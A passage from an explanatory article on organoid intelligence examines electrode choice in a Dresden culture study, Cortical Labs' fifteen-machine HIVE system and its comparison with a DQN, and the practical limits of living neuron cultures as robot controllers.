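The Dresden team found that the choice of electrodes mattered a great deal. It compared three arrangements, all with bursts of pulses and 16 electrodes for the image:

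| Arrangement | Electrodes for feedback | Sessions | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully chosen electrodes | 4 for reward, 4 for punishment | 4 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Feedback spread widely | 16 for reward, 16 for punishment | 12 | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Some electrodes with drifting activity | 16 for reward, 16 for punishment | 39 | 88.0% | 83.3% |

In the best arrangement, the team used moderately active electrodes for the image and stronger ones for the feedback, but avoided any that dominated the recording. This arrangement did about 12 percentage points better than the worst one. Drift seems to account for four of those points and the wider feedback for eight, but the numbers of sessions are too unequal to be sure of the split.

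In later experiments, activity became concentrated in one small area of the chip, and accuracy fell even after the team had applied its methods for choosing electrodes. A robot's owner would have to check the culture regularly and perhaps recalibrate it, which may not work.

The study can't show how much cultures differ from each other because the team had only one. Schottlender and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the work on other cultures and other companies' machines.

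### HIVE: fifteen machines instead of one

Cortical Labs expects cultures to differ and designs its systems accordingly. According to WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), Kagan said that useful systems can't depend on a single culture working perfectly every time. The company therefore linked fifteen CL1 machines and presented the first results at the International Conference on Organoid Intelligence, held for the first time in Washington on 26 and 27 October 2026.

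HIVE had two tests. In one, it had to recognise symbols, and linking seven machines raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%. In the other, it guided a figure across a grid to a target. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, and WATTBA both give these scores, as shares of the highest possible score:

| Player on the grid | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | about 32% |
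| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s deciding each move together | about 70% |
| Groups of CL1s, each with its own part of the task | about 80% |

Cortical Labs doesn't appear to have published a paper or conference abstract on HIVE. The coverage doesn't include how many runs the scores come from, how much the scores varied, what the separate parts of the task were or how long the DQN trained.

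Voting alone could explain the result with symbols. Suppose seven machines are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. With two symbols to choose from, the majority is right whenever at least four machines are, which has the probability

Σ C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ for k = 4 to 7, or about 96.7%

C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k machines out of seven. With four symbols, the wrong votes are split between three alternatives, and the most popular answer is right about 99% of the time, which matches the published figure. The number of symbols in HIVE's test is not public, but the cells could have reached this score without cooperating.

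Voting would help on the grid too. In the best runs of the simulation with Honda, cultures chose the correct move 53% of the time by the fifth episode. If fifteen such cultures made independent errors, their vote would pick the correct move about 85% of the time. The errors of real cultures are unlikely to be fully independent. If most cultures often confuse the same two signals, they will make the same mistakes, and voting won't remove those.

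Combining living tissue has helped elsewhere. According to McRae, the Bristol group's best braille result also came from combining organoids.

### Did the cells divide the work themselves?

Andrés (2026), in *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*, reports that, according to HIVE's creators, the cultures divided the work among themselves without anyone programming them to. WATTBA and Edwards also say this division emerged when the machines became part of a network.

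The spontaneous division is hard to reconcile with accounts of the best score on the grid. WATTBA and Edwards both write that the score rose to about 80% after the researchers divided the task between specialist groups of machines. The spontaneous division may have happened in a different test, or within the groups that the researchers had set up.

Specialisation can also appear without any cooperation. Each culture has its own random layout, so one may respond reliably to the signal for "left" and another to the signal for "ahead". If the software gives more weight to whichever culture has responded correctly to a signal, the software assigns each culture a speciality. To exclude this explanation, Cortical Labs could publish how it combines the machines' outputs and show that the cultures' own responses changed after it linked the machines.

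It is also unclear what feedback each culture should receive when the cultures disagree. Suppose one culture votes for a left turn, but the others outvote it and the agent moves forward to the target. If every culture then receives the feedback for success, the one that voted left gets a reward for the wrong answer. Giving each culture feedback on its own vote would avoid this, but the software would have to judge moves the agent never made. The company says it now wants to study how signals and feedback pass between the linked machines.

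### The DQN's 32%

The DQN's score of 32% doesn't mean that HIVE plays better than a well-trained DQN, because DQNs in the study with Honda reached about 75% of the maximum after long training, which is between HIVE's two scores. HIVE may have used that study's task and short training. The best single machine scored 1.25 times as high as the DQN, the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues found for runs with rests, but the HIVE figures are rounded and the match could be a coincidence.

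The comparison was also between as many as fifteen cultures and what seems to have been a single DQN. Programmers have long combined several learning programs to get steadier results, and fifteen DQNs could vote as easily as fifteen cultures. Without a test of voting DQNs, the jump from 40% to 70% shows the benefit of voting but is little evidence of how cells compare with software.

HIVE's comparison with its own single machines is more informative, and suggests that a group can be much more dependable than its members. WATTBA reports that the other cultures compensate when one performs badly, and that the system keeps working if one stops responding. Simple voting would have the same effect. In the example with two symbols, losing one of seven machines lowers the accuracy only from 96.7% to 94.2%, if a coin toss settles ties.

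This dependability requires more hardware. Fifteen machines would cost $525,000 at the single-unit price TechSpot gives, and they would draw about 340 watts at the CL1's usual power. They would also be far too bulky for a robot dog to carry, so the robot would need a radio link to its cells. Radio works badly in caves and collapsed buildings, where such a robot might be sent.

### A controller that dies

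If a culture works for only about four months, a robot in constant use would need about three cultures a year, and someone would have to start growing each one two months before the previous one failed. Nexithon Technologies points out that data centres plan for equipment that is always on and predictable, and have no established way to account for a component that needs food and decays.

The culture's short life would matter less if training were quick and its effects lasted. A run in the simulation took well under an hour, which would be little time to spend for four months of good steering. But nobody has shown that a culture keeps a skill for even a day, and if the skill fades overnight, the robot would need training every morning.

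Brain cells could be useful because their connections keep changing, but this also makes it hard for them to retain what they learn. Engineers can switch off learning in a program once it performs well, whereas a culture's connections keep changing even without any input. A working robot needs cells that adapt to a new obstacle while keeping what they learned last week. Brains manage this partly through sleep and through specialised regions that a flat culture doesn't have.

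### Why can't anyone copy a trained culture?

A small DQN like the one in the simulation stores everything it has learned in about 43 numbers. A programmer can copy them to a thousand robots in seconds, and every robot will steer the same way. If a later change makes the steering worse, the programmer can restore the old numbers.

What a culture has learned, if anything, is stored not in a file but in the strength and position of its connections, the condition of its cells and processes that run at several different speeds. Zhou and colleagues represent all this with one symbol, θ, which they call a mathematical proxy, and they don't model the mechanisms behind it. They can use θ to express that the culture changes, but no one can use it to calculate the culture's state.

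Researchers also can't measure the state directly. If each of 100,000 neurons had only a hundred connections, there would be ten million connection strengths to record. The 60 electrodes detect spikes, but these don't reveal the strengths because many different networks could produce the same spikes. An electron microscope could map the wiring in much more detail, but a technician would first have to kill the culture and slice it.

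A perfect map of a trained culture would be of little use, because there is no way to copy it into another culture, even one grown from the same frozen vial. Freezing the trained culture would not help either, because the method laboratories use for these neurons preserves individual cells but not the connections between them.

The training recipe is easier to copy. Zhou and colleagues report that their best stimulation settings also worked in new cultures, but leave open how widely those settings transfer. With a reliable recipe, a company could train many cultures in parallel, but would still have to train and test each one. A fleet of a thousand robots would need a thousand training sessions, and another thousand a few months later.

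An engineer could instead record how a trained culture responds to many signals and build a program that gives the same responses. The program would copy the culture's behaviour at the time of the recording but not how it would have adapted later, and that ability to adapt is the reason for using cells. If the program steered well enough, the robot would no longer need the culture.

Safety testing would also be harder. A regulator can test one copy of a program and apply the result to every identical copy, but each culture would need its own test, and the result might be valid only for that week.

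### Twenty machines in Singapore

Researchers could answer some of these questions using the 20 machines at the National University of Singapore. The machines have been running since August, according to Samaniego's (2026) *Singapur ya tiene un centro de datos con neuronas humanas vivas*. Nexithon Technologies reports that the neuroscientist Rickie Patani leads the work of growing the cells and that DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, supplied money and engineering. DayOne plans to move the rack from the university to one of its commercial data centres and test it there under real workloads.

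It seems early for Chong to say the rack "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application." IFLScience's *New "Biological Data Center" Uses Millions Of Living Human Brain Cells* (2026) describes the machines' current abilities as playing video games such as Pong and Doom, and no results from the Singapore rack seem to be public.

Twenty cultures would be enough for a useful repeat of the navigation study. The university could use the twelve published settings on cells it had grown itself, giving ten cultures real feedback and the other ten feedback recorded from other cultures. It could retest all twenty after a day and after a week to see whether any skill lasts. It could also report each culture's score separately, which would give the first public measure of how much these machines differ.

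Such a test would not be fully independent, because Cortical Labs made the machines and their operating system, and DayOne has invested in the project. The university could reduce that concern by publishing its analysis plan before the first run and the raw spike recordings after it.
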